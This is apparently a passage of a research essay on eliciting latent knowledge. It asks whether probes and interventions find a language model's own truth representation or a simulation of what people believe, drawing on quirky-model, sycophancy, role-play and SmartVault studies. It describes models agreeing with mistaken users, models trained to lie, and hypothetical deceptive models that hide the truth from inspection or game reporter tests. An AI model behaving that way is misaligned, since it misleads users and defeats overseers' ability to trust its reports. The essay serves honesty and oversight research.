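Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. He adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he thinks 312 + 45 is 457. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, so he puts Cape Town in the north and New York in the south. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

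Some of these mistakes don't depend on the truth, unlike the lies in the ally and rival game. A model can judge a review as Bob would by looking for the word "wonderful", without working out whether the reviewer liked the product. Changing the truth feature at any layer might then have no effect on the answer, as the argument's central case requires. To reproduce Bob's arithmetic mistakes, though, the model probably has to work out the correct sum before it can alter it.

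The main experiment fitted probes on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's own answer coincide, so a probe could learn either. With Bob, they come apart. To compare the results across models and topics, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

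Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC for the correct answer on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts but scored against the correct answers. A probe that recovers 100% does as well as if Alice had been answering, and one that recovers 0% does no better than the probe fitted to Bob's answers.

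The best method, a form of logistic regression that reads the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89%. It used the earliest layer where the probe worked well on Alice's prompts, usually a middle layer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

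That average combines very different results across topics. The probe recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews but only 40% on science questions. On capital cities and authors, the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so there was almost no gap to recover.

In the later layers, probes fitted on Alice's prompts sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the truth, much as the ally-fitted probes inverted for rivals. A new probe fitted to correct labels on Bob's hard questions could still recover the truth, with an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on his own prompts also tracked his view on Alice's prompts, even though the model answered those correctly.

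Both views were therefore present whichever name appeared, which supports the premise that a model can represent the truth and someone else's opinion at once. The models also answer with Bob's view while the correct answer remains readable, and this supports part of the premise about the answer path.

Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns hoped would find a model's own view without labels, did less well here. It recovered 54% of the gap on average when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the data, including Bob's. It did this poorly even though the researchers used Alice's labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". These results suggest that an unlabelled search is harder when the data contains two competing views.

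The fine-tuning may also have made the two views easier to find than they would be in an ordinary model. Mallen and colleagues changed the weights as little as they could, yet they suspect the training overwrote some of the original circuitry. With this lighter training, the best method recovered 76% of the gap on the hard questions, compared with 69% when they retrained all the weights of the same models. Like Burns, they doubt that a network would keep a separate view for every person it has read about.

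### Which feature the test would select for Bob

If the name in the prompt switches these models' answer between the truth $t$ and Bob's view $b$, the worked model predicts that the test results will depend on the name. With Bob in the prompt, pushing along the truth direction should do nothing, while pushing along the direction for Bob's view should change the answer. With Alice in the prompt, the results should be reversed. The same test on the same network would therefore select the feature for Bob's view with one name and the truth feature with the other, while an answer feature would pass with both.

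Mallen and colleagues ran part of such a test. They reflected the activations along a probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - 2\,\langle h - \mu,\, w\rangle\, w$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ has length one. If we apply this to the activation $t\,u + b\,v$ from version A, with an average of zero and $w = u$, we get $-t\,u + b\,v$. The reflection flips the truth feature and leaves Bob's view unchanged.

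They applied it to Bob's prompts and checked how well the model still gave Bob's answers. Reflecting along the difference in mean activations disrupted those answers far more than reflecting along a logistic regression direction, as Marks and Tegmark had also found. But even the difference in means had only a small effect in the middle layers, where it was the most robust guide to the truth. In the early layers, all the reflections made the answers nearly random, probably because they produced activations unlike any the network normally processes.

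We would expect the small effect seen in the middle layers if the truth feature were not on the path that produces Bob's answers. But the experiment did not compare a direction for correct answers with a direction for Bob's answers, so it can't show which one the test would select. Mallen and colleagues suggest intervening on Alice's representations in Bob's contexts as future work.

Park and colleagues later included quirky models among the benchmarks for their causal knowledge score, but the score uses only the correct answer, so it doesn't provide this comparison either.

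### When a user states a wrong opinion

Researchers trained Bob into the models. Sycophancy is a more natural case, since models agree with mistaken users without anybody intending it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one condition, each prompt also included a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B".

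The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures overstate how often the user's opinion overrode what a model knew, because they include questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

To see where the opinion takes over, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to get a score $l$ for each of the four options at every layer. They rescaled the score of option $x$ as

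$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l)}{\max(l) - \min(l)}$$

Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the favourite option gets 1 and the least favoured gets 0. If the four scores were 2, 5, 3 and 1, the third option would get 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Runs with and without the user's opinion separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct answer moved ahead when the opinion was absent, while the user's answer moved ahead when it was present and took a decisive lead at about layer 19.

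In the paper's measurements, the correct answer never established a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion. This seems to conflict with the paper's title, which suggests that the model settles on the truth and the opinion then overrides it. The result is consistent with the worked model, because the logit lens measures only how far an activation already favours each output. It would miss a truth feature that favours no particular letter. Fitting a truth probe at layer 19 would show whether the correct answer was still readable there.

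Wang and colleagues also copied whole activations between runs with and without the opinion. Copying from the run without the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, while copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they copied the activations at layer 32, the last layer, so the experiment doesn't show what displaced the correct answer thirteen layers earlier.

It is also unclear whether the models simulate the user at all, because the prompt contains the letter that the user prefers and a model could copy it. When the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person ("they believe") instead of the user, agreement was 13.6 percentage points lower on average, although the letter was still there. This is evidence against copying as the whole explanation. But it also means that representing somebody's belief is not enough to make a model adopt it, since both prompts state a belief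 equally clearly.

The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference, at most 4.4 points in any model. Wang and colleagues say this is because the models don't encode expertise. Their evidence is that the activations for beginners and experts overlapped when projected onto a few main dimensions. This overlap doesn't establish that expertise isn't encoded, because a probe might still recover it from the full activations. In that case, the models would encode expertise without using it here.

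The mechanism may also vary between models. *When Truth Is Overridden* studied questions with a correct answer, but people also want models to agree with their opinions on taste or politics. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of agreement and reports that their representations are more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction that controls one kind of agreement in one model may therefore not transfer to the other kind or to another model.

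*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. If so, sycophancy may resemble instructed lying, in which the model seems to work out the truth before moving away from it. Intervening on the truth feature in an early layer could then still change the answer, so the output-based test would reject the feature only in later layers.

### Role-play and the truth readout

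People can also get a model to say false things by asking it to play somebody who believed them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each of these personas they wrote statements of several kinds. Four of the kinds cover every combination of truth and the persona's opinion:

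| | The persona would accept it | The persona would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Facts already known in that era | Facts that the era rejected |
| False today | The era's false beliefs | Other falsehoods on the same topics |

The claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves is a disagreement case between Darwin and modern science, because it was one of the false beliefs of his era.

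The researchers fitted a truth probe to Marks and Tegmark's statements and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B on 300 in-character answers for each persona. The model took on the persona's identity in 98.4% of its replies to questions such as where it was born. But the training raised the score of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Facts already known in that era scored 0.86.

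The model's behaviour was consistent with this. Sturgeon and colleagues presented a claim as the model's own, then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. The model stood by the era's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for facts known in that era. It often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the persona.

Role-play did affect the truth readout. For every persona, both prompting and the in-character training lowered the scores of the era's false beliefs less than those of other falsehoods on the same topics. The difference was small and did not move the false beliefs into the range of true statements.

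Two other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training uses a written description of a persona's voice and worldview, then trains the model further on descriptions it has written of itself in that role. The other kind trains a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and makes it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

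| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern the era's false beliefs. The last row concerns different falsehoods, and its truth-scale figure comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They still suggest that the second premise depends on how a model came to answer with someone else's beliefs. A light change of role leaves the truth readout almost unchanged, but some other training moves it. Nobody knows which of these cases a model trained for years on human approval would resemble.

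Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to separate the era's false beliefs from other falsehoods. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two were almost exactly at right angles, as in version A. This supports version A less than it seems to, because unrelated directions in a space this large are usually nearly at right angles, and the second probe may detect something other than the persona's opinion, such as how plausible a claim sounds.

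A statement's score on the truth scale predicted whether the model would defend it. The model defended about 7% of the era's false beliefs scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. But this is a correlation, and the main experiments did not include steering along either direction. The four kinds of statement would suit a steering experiment well, because truth and the persona's opinion vary independently across them.

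### Changing the speaker before running the test

If the output-based test selects someone else's view whenever the model answers with that view, its defenders could reply that researchers can run it where the model has a reason to answer truthfully.

Burns described such a situation in 2022, in which a prompt contains a series of questions too hard for any person, each followed by its correct answer. A model that could identify these answers as correct and was good at predicting text should predict that the next answer will be correct too, which would require working out what is true. A less direct prompt might only suggest that the writer could be truthful and unusually well informed. A model that accounts for several possible writers might then work out the truth to predict what that writer would say.

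Burns wanted the prompt to make the model represent the truth, which he thought was much easier than making it state the truth. The output-based test needs the model to state the truth, because the test selects directions by their effect on answers. If a prompt can make the model do this, researchers could find the direction that changes its answers in that context, then read the same direction in contexts where the model answers as people would. In a quirky model, they would select the direction in Alice's contexts, where the model answers truthfully, and read it in Bob's, where it doesn't.

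The 89% result suggests that the reading step can work in the middle layers. The selection step is less reliable, because an answer feature would also pass the test with Alice and would then reproduce Bob's mistakes after the switch to Bob. Researchers would have to rule this out by testing questions where they already know Alice and Bob disagree.

They know this in Alice's case because they wrote the labels. Nobody can write Burns's prompt the same way, because it needs correct answers to questions that no person can answer. A practical version would have to use questions with known answers or tell the model to be truthful. The model might then simulate a better-informed person instead of using its own information.

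Suppose people can check 1,000 questions, and the simulated expert is right about all of them. The expert is wrong about ten of another 50 questions that nobody can check. A model would get a perfect score on the checked questions whether it answered from the truth feature or from the expert's view. If it answers from the expert's view, the test will select that view, including its ten mistakes. People can't confirm that the model has stopped simulating the expert, because its answers would change only on questions they can't check.

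*Split Personality Training* (2026) faces a similar problem. It trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge, instead of training a separate network to interpret activations. The second persona can draw directly on the model's internal states, but researchers still need a reason to think it reports those states rather than what its trainers would accept.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what a quirky model's internal truth readings normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples from Bob. The detector needs a set of questions on which the model answers from the truth. If the model simulates people on the easy questions too, it can do the same on the hard ones without producing an unusual pattern. Mallen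 and colleagues acknowledge that a model might never rely on the truth and might go wrong only on questions that people can't supervise. Their experiments do not cover that case, because the name Alice or Bob determines how the model answers.

The procedure can at least be tested with simulated labellers who know less than today's researchers. Researchers could tune it using only statements that Darwin's contemporaries would have labelled correctly, then check whether the feature it selects gets modern facts right. Success would be evidence that the procedure can go beyond what its labellers knew, but it would not confirm answers that no one today can check.

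The worked model's fourth prediction, that a context that elicits truthful answers restores the truth direction's effect, remains untested. The quirky models meet its preconditions, because a name switches their answers and the truth stays readable with either name, but Mallen and colleagues did not measure the truth direction's effect under both names. The ablations in the ally and rival game are also inconclusive, because they may not have removed the bit.

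A proper test would push a quirky model along the same truth direction, at the same layer and with the same strength, once with Alice in the prompt and once with Bob. The prediction would hold if the answers changed only when Alice was in the prompt. If they changed equally in both cases, the direction would more likely be an answer feature. Mallen and colleagues have released the models and datasets needed for this experiment.

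## Choosing between the features on questions people get wrong

Researchers invented Bob's mistakes and know the right answer to every question, so they can check which feature in a quirky model tracks the truth. For an ordinary model, they need a trustworthy label for a question on which the two features disagree. That label is evidence for one feature over the other, regardless of how much either affects the model's answers.

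### How many labels the choice takes

Suppose a search has left two candidates, the truth feature and the human-simulation feature, which differ on 1% of questions. If researchers label 500 randomly chosen questions, about 495 of the labels will fit both candidates equally well. Only about five will help researchers choose between them, and there is a 0.7% chance that none will.

Suppose that each of five useful labels has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the researchers keep the candidate that matches the majority. They choose wrongly if at least three labels are wrong, which has probability

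$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.00856$$

or 0.86%. A random sample of 500 won't always contain exactly five useful questions. If we allow for this and settle ties with a coin toss, the risk rises to about 2.7%.

Researchers can find disagreement cases without knowing any answers, so they can do better than labelling questions at random. They can run both probes on 10,000 unlabelled questions and label only from the hundred or so where the readings differ. Fifteen of these labels, of the same quality as before, would lead to the wrong choice about once in 30,000 attempts. If the search leaves seven rivals to the truth feature instead of one, researchers need disagreement cases for each. With five labels per rival, the chance that at least one rival beats the truth feature could be as high as 6%.

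This arithmetic assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated to popular opinion. Labellers who share every common misconception might be right on 99% of all questions but wrong on the 1% where the two features disagree. All five useful labels would then favour the human-simulation feature, and labelling more questions would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

Even one shared mistake can be enough to favor the human-simulation feature, as it was for the SmartVault's reporter. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an AI that learns from a long list of true and false answers, one of which has the wrong label. If the list had 500 labels, the human-simulation feature would match all of them and the truth feature would match 499. In the paper's example, the questioner then asks the AI whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes because the questioner believes it is.

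The same problem limits a simpler method, asking a model to judge its own statements. Anthropic tried this on models it had trained to lie. Simple prompting detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best variant, which used a model fine-tuned for honesty as the judge, reached 0.88. Truth probes and honesty steering did worse than the simple methods. But a model that answers with the human view would probably also judge its answers by that view, and so approve the misconceptions that researchers want to find.

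### Where sound labels could come from

Reliable labels must come from a source that does not share the mistakes of the person the model simulates, such as later events. Researchers can record what each candidate feature indicates about next year's events and wait to see which is right.

Friedl and colleagues describe a case in which a hidden fact later became observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. His observation also corrected the calculated position by one degree. A model with better calculations might have disagreed with the astronomers about the position, and Galle's observation would have provided the label.

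Outcomes make noisy labels. If the model's information makes an event 70% likely, the best guess will be wrong 30% of the time. Five such labels lead to choosing the wrong feature about 16% of the time, and reducing that risk below 2% takes about 25. The events must also be more recent than the model's training text. Otherwise the text may include their outcomes, and the people the model simulates may know them too.

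Researchers can get an answer without waiting by using a hidden measurement. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a model answers questions about the weather from one station's reports, while its trainers check the answers against a different station. The first station's wind gauge then jams and always shows "no wind". Someone who saw only that station's reports might believe them, but the second station's reports can show that they are wrong. In the SmartVault, a scale under the diamond, known only to the researchers, could similarly show whether the diamond is still there.

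The human view can also be wrong when nothing is hidden. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator its camera feed and laser measurements. The operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may estimate distances much better than the operator from the same information. People could label those distances by measuring them with a tape measure.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras to the SmartVault, perhaps watching one another so that a robber would struggle to tamper with them all. They object that a sophisticated enough plan might still succeed, and that needing ever more sensors for protection against one's own AI would be unstable. These objections are weaker if the extra sensors only supply labels for choosing a feature, because the sensors then need to be right in a few past cases rather than in every future one. However, a scale added as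 an extra sensor could not detect a fake diamond of the right weight, so its labels would repeat the camera's mistake.

Experts can label statements about subjects that the simulated person doesn't understand. A marine biologist can label the goldfish statement correctly, which rules out a feature that tracks the ordinary person's view. But, as with changing the speaker, these labels can't rule out a feature that simulates a marine biologist.

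Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns training strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out choosing a feature this way. Researchers who read two candidate features from a model's activations can compare them on the same question, even if the model gives only one answer.

### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns hoped to choose between the features without labels, by taking a model with more knowledge than people have and giving it questions no person can answer. In the SmartVault, for example, nobody watching the video could tell whether a particular bolt inside the wall moved at 3:14 a.m., but the predictor might need that information. The feature for the human view should give probabilities near 50% on such questions. If another candidate feature gives probabilities near 0% or 100% each time, Burns would take it to represent the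 model's own view.

A linear probe's probabilities can mislead, because doubling the probe's weights pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, and contrast-consistent search also trains its probes to be confident. A fairer measure is the spread of a candidate's raw scores on the hard questions divided by their spread on the easy ones. In the worked model, this ratio would be near one for $t$, which is about +1 or −1 on both kinds of question. It would be near zero for the human view $h$, which is +1 or −1 on the easy questions and near zero on the hard ones.

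A commenter on Burns's proposal objected that people can be confidently wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's review of prize entries, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two frames, the footage shows no sign of it. People would be almost certain that the diamond was safe, so confidence in the human view would be just as high as in the model's own.

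Burns replied that researchers can choose only questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work. I think it works against a feature that simulates an ordinary person who admits ignorance, but less well against other candidates. Many people speak confidently about next year's election, and a feature for what they would *say* could reflect that confidence. A simulated expert may also be confident and wrong about things ordinary people know nothing about.

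The Alignment Research Center found another problem with a related proposal, which rewards a reporter if its answers vary with the state of the predictor. A human simulator could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers about the bolt would then be definite but unrelated to the bolt's actual state. A network is unlikely to learn this unless training rewards it for confident answers. Burns's criterion is therefore safer for choosing a feature in a finished model than as a training target. He accepted that his proposal, as it stood, would not withstand such training.

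The commenter also worried that a deceptive model might represent only what a human would believe, and not the truth, when researchers examine it. In that case, no candidate should be confident about the bolt, which would at least give the researchers a warning.

Burns suggested a different test for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. The misaligned AI could be as well informed as the model, so confidence would not distinguish its view from the model's own. But the two views would differ exactly when the misaligned AI lied, and a deliberate liar has to keep track of its lies. Burns therefore expected the activations representing the misaligned AI's view to predict the disagreements better than those representing the model's own view. This test wouldn't identify the human view, because people who are honestly mistaken don't know when they are wrong.

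### Whether the truth is simpler to read

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, replied to Burns that rival views might not be a serious problem. If a model represents truth linearly, a probe can read it with a single weighted sum. Calculating answers that merely look true to people seems much more complicated. A search restricted to very simple probes should therefore find the truth, and Christiano thought stricter consistency checks could easily rule out any remaining alternatives.

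Christiano's reply holds only if reporting the truth is simpler than using the model's knowledge to work out which answer minimises the loss. He thought this was more likely than not to be true for at least some time after models pass human level, and he considered testing it a priority.

The comparison favours truth if the probe would have to calculate the human view itself, but in the worked model the network has already calculated it. When $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, a linear probe can read either feature equally easily, so simplicity doesn't favour either one. Consistency checks don't help either if the simulated person's views are consistent. Quirky models also seem to calculate the human view themselves, since linear probes could read Bob's view as well as the truth. Christiano's reply is more persuasive for a network that stores only the ingredients of a person's belief and combines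 them when a question requires it, as Llama-3-70B does for characters in a story.

If the model doesn't represent truth linearly, selecting for simplicity can favour the wrong feature. Suppose two components of the activation are each always 1 or -1, all four combinations are equally common, and a statement is true exactly when the components have the same sign. Every linear probe on those components then has an AUROC of 0.5 for truth. But if the human view lies along its own direction, a linear probe can read it perfectly.

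*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives a reason to expect honest answering to be more complex than predicting human answers. A model that answers honestly needs a complete translation from its internal language of reasoning into ordinary language, whereas a model that predicts a person's answer can treat the question as a string of characters and look up what it has already concluded the person will say. The post takes this difference in complexity as a starting assumption. The difference matters mainly for which answering method training will produce. The truth might still be easy to read from a finished network with a probe, even if the network doesn't use it to answer.

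### Telling apart classifiers that give the same answers

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, described a more general version of this problem. Two classifiers give identical answers on every input in some set, but only one performs the intended task. Researchers must identify it without labels for any inputs on which the two differ. In the hard version they can't see those inputs, and in a relaxed version they can see them unlabelled. In one of Marks's examples, one classifier identifies what is true and the other identifies what smart people think is true, and the two agree on statements that people judge reliably.

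Marks and his collaborators tested a method called SHIFT on a simpler case. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it could have learned to predict either gender or profession. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, its predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time.

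They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the original biographies. They identified 55 of these as related to gender, based on the text that activated them and the words they promoted. When they ablated those 55, accuracy for profession on the balanced set rose to 89%. Retraining the classifier on the original biographies with the features still ablated raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data.

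SHIFT chooses features by their effect on the output, which is appropriate here because the aim is to learn what a particular classifier uses. If one classifier's score is $3t$ and another's is $3h$, ablation will correctly find $u$ in the first and $v$ in the second. Someone still has to recognise which direction represents truth. Marks expected this step to fail completely because he saw no obvious way to tell a feature for "true" from one for "true according to smart humans".

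A commenter pointed out that SHIFT might depend on seeing cases where the classifiers differ. The researchers had used general text to train and interpret the autoencoders, and that text presumably includes female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that they could have interpreted the features about as well from the original biographies alone. A feature that responds to female pronouns is recognisable there, and it would be odd if it responded to them only in sentences about nurses. He admitted that larger models and subtler behaviour might be harder to handle.

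His reply works for gender because the alternative interpretation is far-fetched. For truth, the alternative is that the feature simulates human judgement, which is the possibility under investigation, and statements people get right fit both interpretations. General text does contain statements people get wrong, where the two interpretations differ, but researchers again need sound labels to identify them.

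Marks hoped that studying how features interact would help more than studying the text that activates them. Another commenter suggested looking for a feature that represents how smart the questioner is and helps determine the content of the answer, not just its wording. Such a feature would be good evidence of human simulation, but its absence would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a model could simulate the same average person for every questioner.

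Marks thought the measurement version of the problem was more promising. A classifier that predicts what the SmartVault's camera shows must depend on information about the camera, but one that tracks the diamond need not. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar test, which would recognise a human simulator by signs that it contains a model of a person. Its counterexample was a simulator so scrambled that nobody could extract that model. This concern is serious if developers train a reporter to pass the inspection, but less serious if they inspect a network that was never trained to pass it.

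### Moving a premise and reading the conclusion

A causal test can also measure something other than the model's answer. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) changed how true a premise appeared inside a model and measured how true the conclusion then appeared. A truth feature that does not affect the model's answers could pass this test if the model uses it for inference.

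The questions come from school science. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt describes two premises as correct, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. It then calls one of the two answers either correct or incorrect.

Schouten and colleagues fitted truth directions in several ways, including taking the difference between average activations. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they pushed the activations at each premise's verdict ("correct") and the full stop after it towards falsity, each time by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then read the model's internal verdict on the answer along the same direction. The probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for answers that the premises supported, and rose for answers that they contradicted.

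The opposite signs matter because a push that simply carried over from the premises to the answer would have made both kinds of answer look less true. The result suggests that the direction plays some part in inference, although ten points is a modest effect. However, in the 7B model, replacing a premise with random characters often changed a probe's reading about as much as the original premise did, particularly for probes fitted without premises. To be convincing, the test should therefore show that the effect depends on how the premise and conclusion are related.

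If a push along $u$ at a premise in the worked model moved the conclusion along $u$ without changing any answer, the truth feature would affect the model's inferences, as a belief should. We could then no longer conclude that the model does not use the truth feature.

But the human-simulation feature could also pass. A person who stopped believing that December falls in New York's winter would also lose confidence in "December", so a good simulation of that person should do the same. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about specific people but acknowledge that a model's beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones. Their data are mostly facts that people accept, so the direction may be a mixture of the two.

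The test could separate the features if the inference depended on something that people get wrong. For example, the premise could be "This goldfish learned to push a lever in March" and the conclusion "It will still push the lever in June". The conclusion is plausible only to someone who accepts that goldfish can remember things for months. They can, so moving the premise along the truth direction should move the conclusion the same way. Doing the same with the human-view direction should have little effect, because the simulated person expects the fish to forget whether or not it learned. Researchers would need to know this fact about goldfish memory, but they could use it in many such inferences.

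A similar proposal in the Alignment Research Center's prize review changes the predictor's state just enough to alter the reporter's answer to one question, then checks the reporter's answers to other questions. A reporter trained to pass this test could learn to detect such interventions, but Schouten and colleagues tested models that had no such training.

### Why researchers can't simply reverse the test

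If the output-based test rejects the truth feature in a human-simulating model, keeping the candidate that does *not* change the answers won't reliably identify the truth feature either. This would correctly choose $u$ over $v$ in version A, but every direction perpendicular to $v$ also leaves the answers unchanged. In a 4,096-dimensional space, these directions fill 4,095 dimensions and could encode the statement's length, its language or nothing at all.

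Requiring the candidate to behave like a truth feature removes most of these directions, but not all. A direction that represents another person's view could pass if that view doesn't affect the current answer, as Bob's might not when the prompt names Alice. Some of the probe-only features from the ablation experiments could also pass. An intervention too weak to change anything would make the problem worse, because the reversed rule counts the lack of effect in the candidate's favour.

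The reversed rule also gives the wrong result in an honest model, where the truth feature changes the answers and the human-simulation feature does not. The researcher would discard the truth feature and keep the human-simulation feature. To apply the rule safely, the researcher must first know that the model answers as people would. Checking this requires disagreement cases with reliable labels, which the researcher could use to choose between the features directly.
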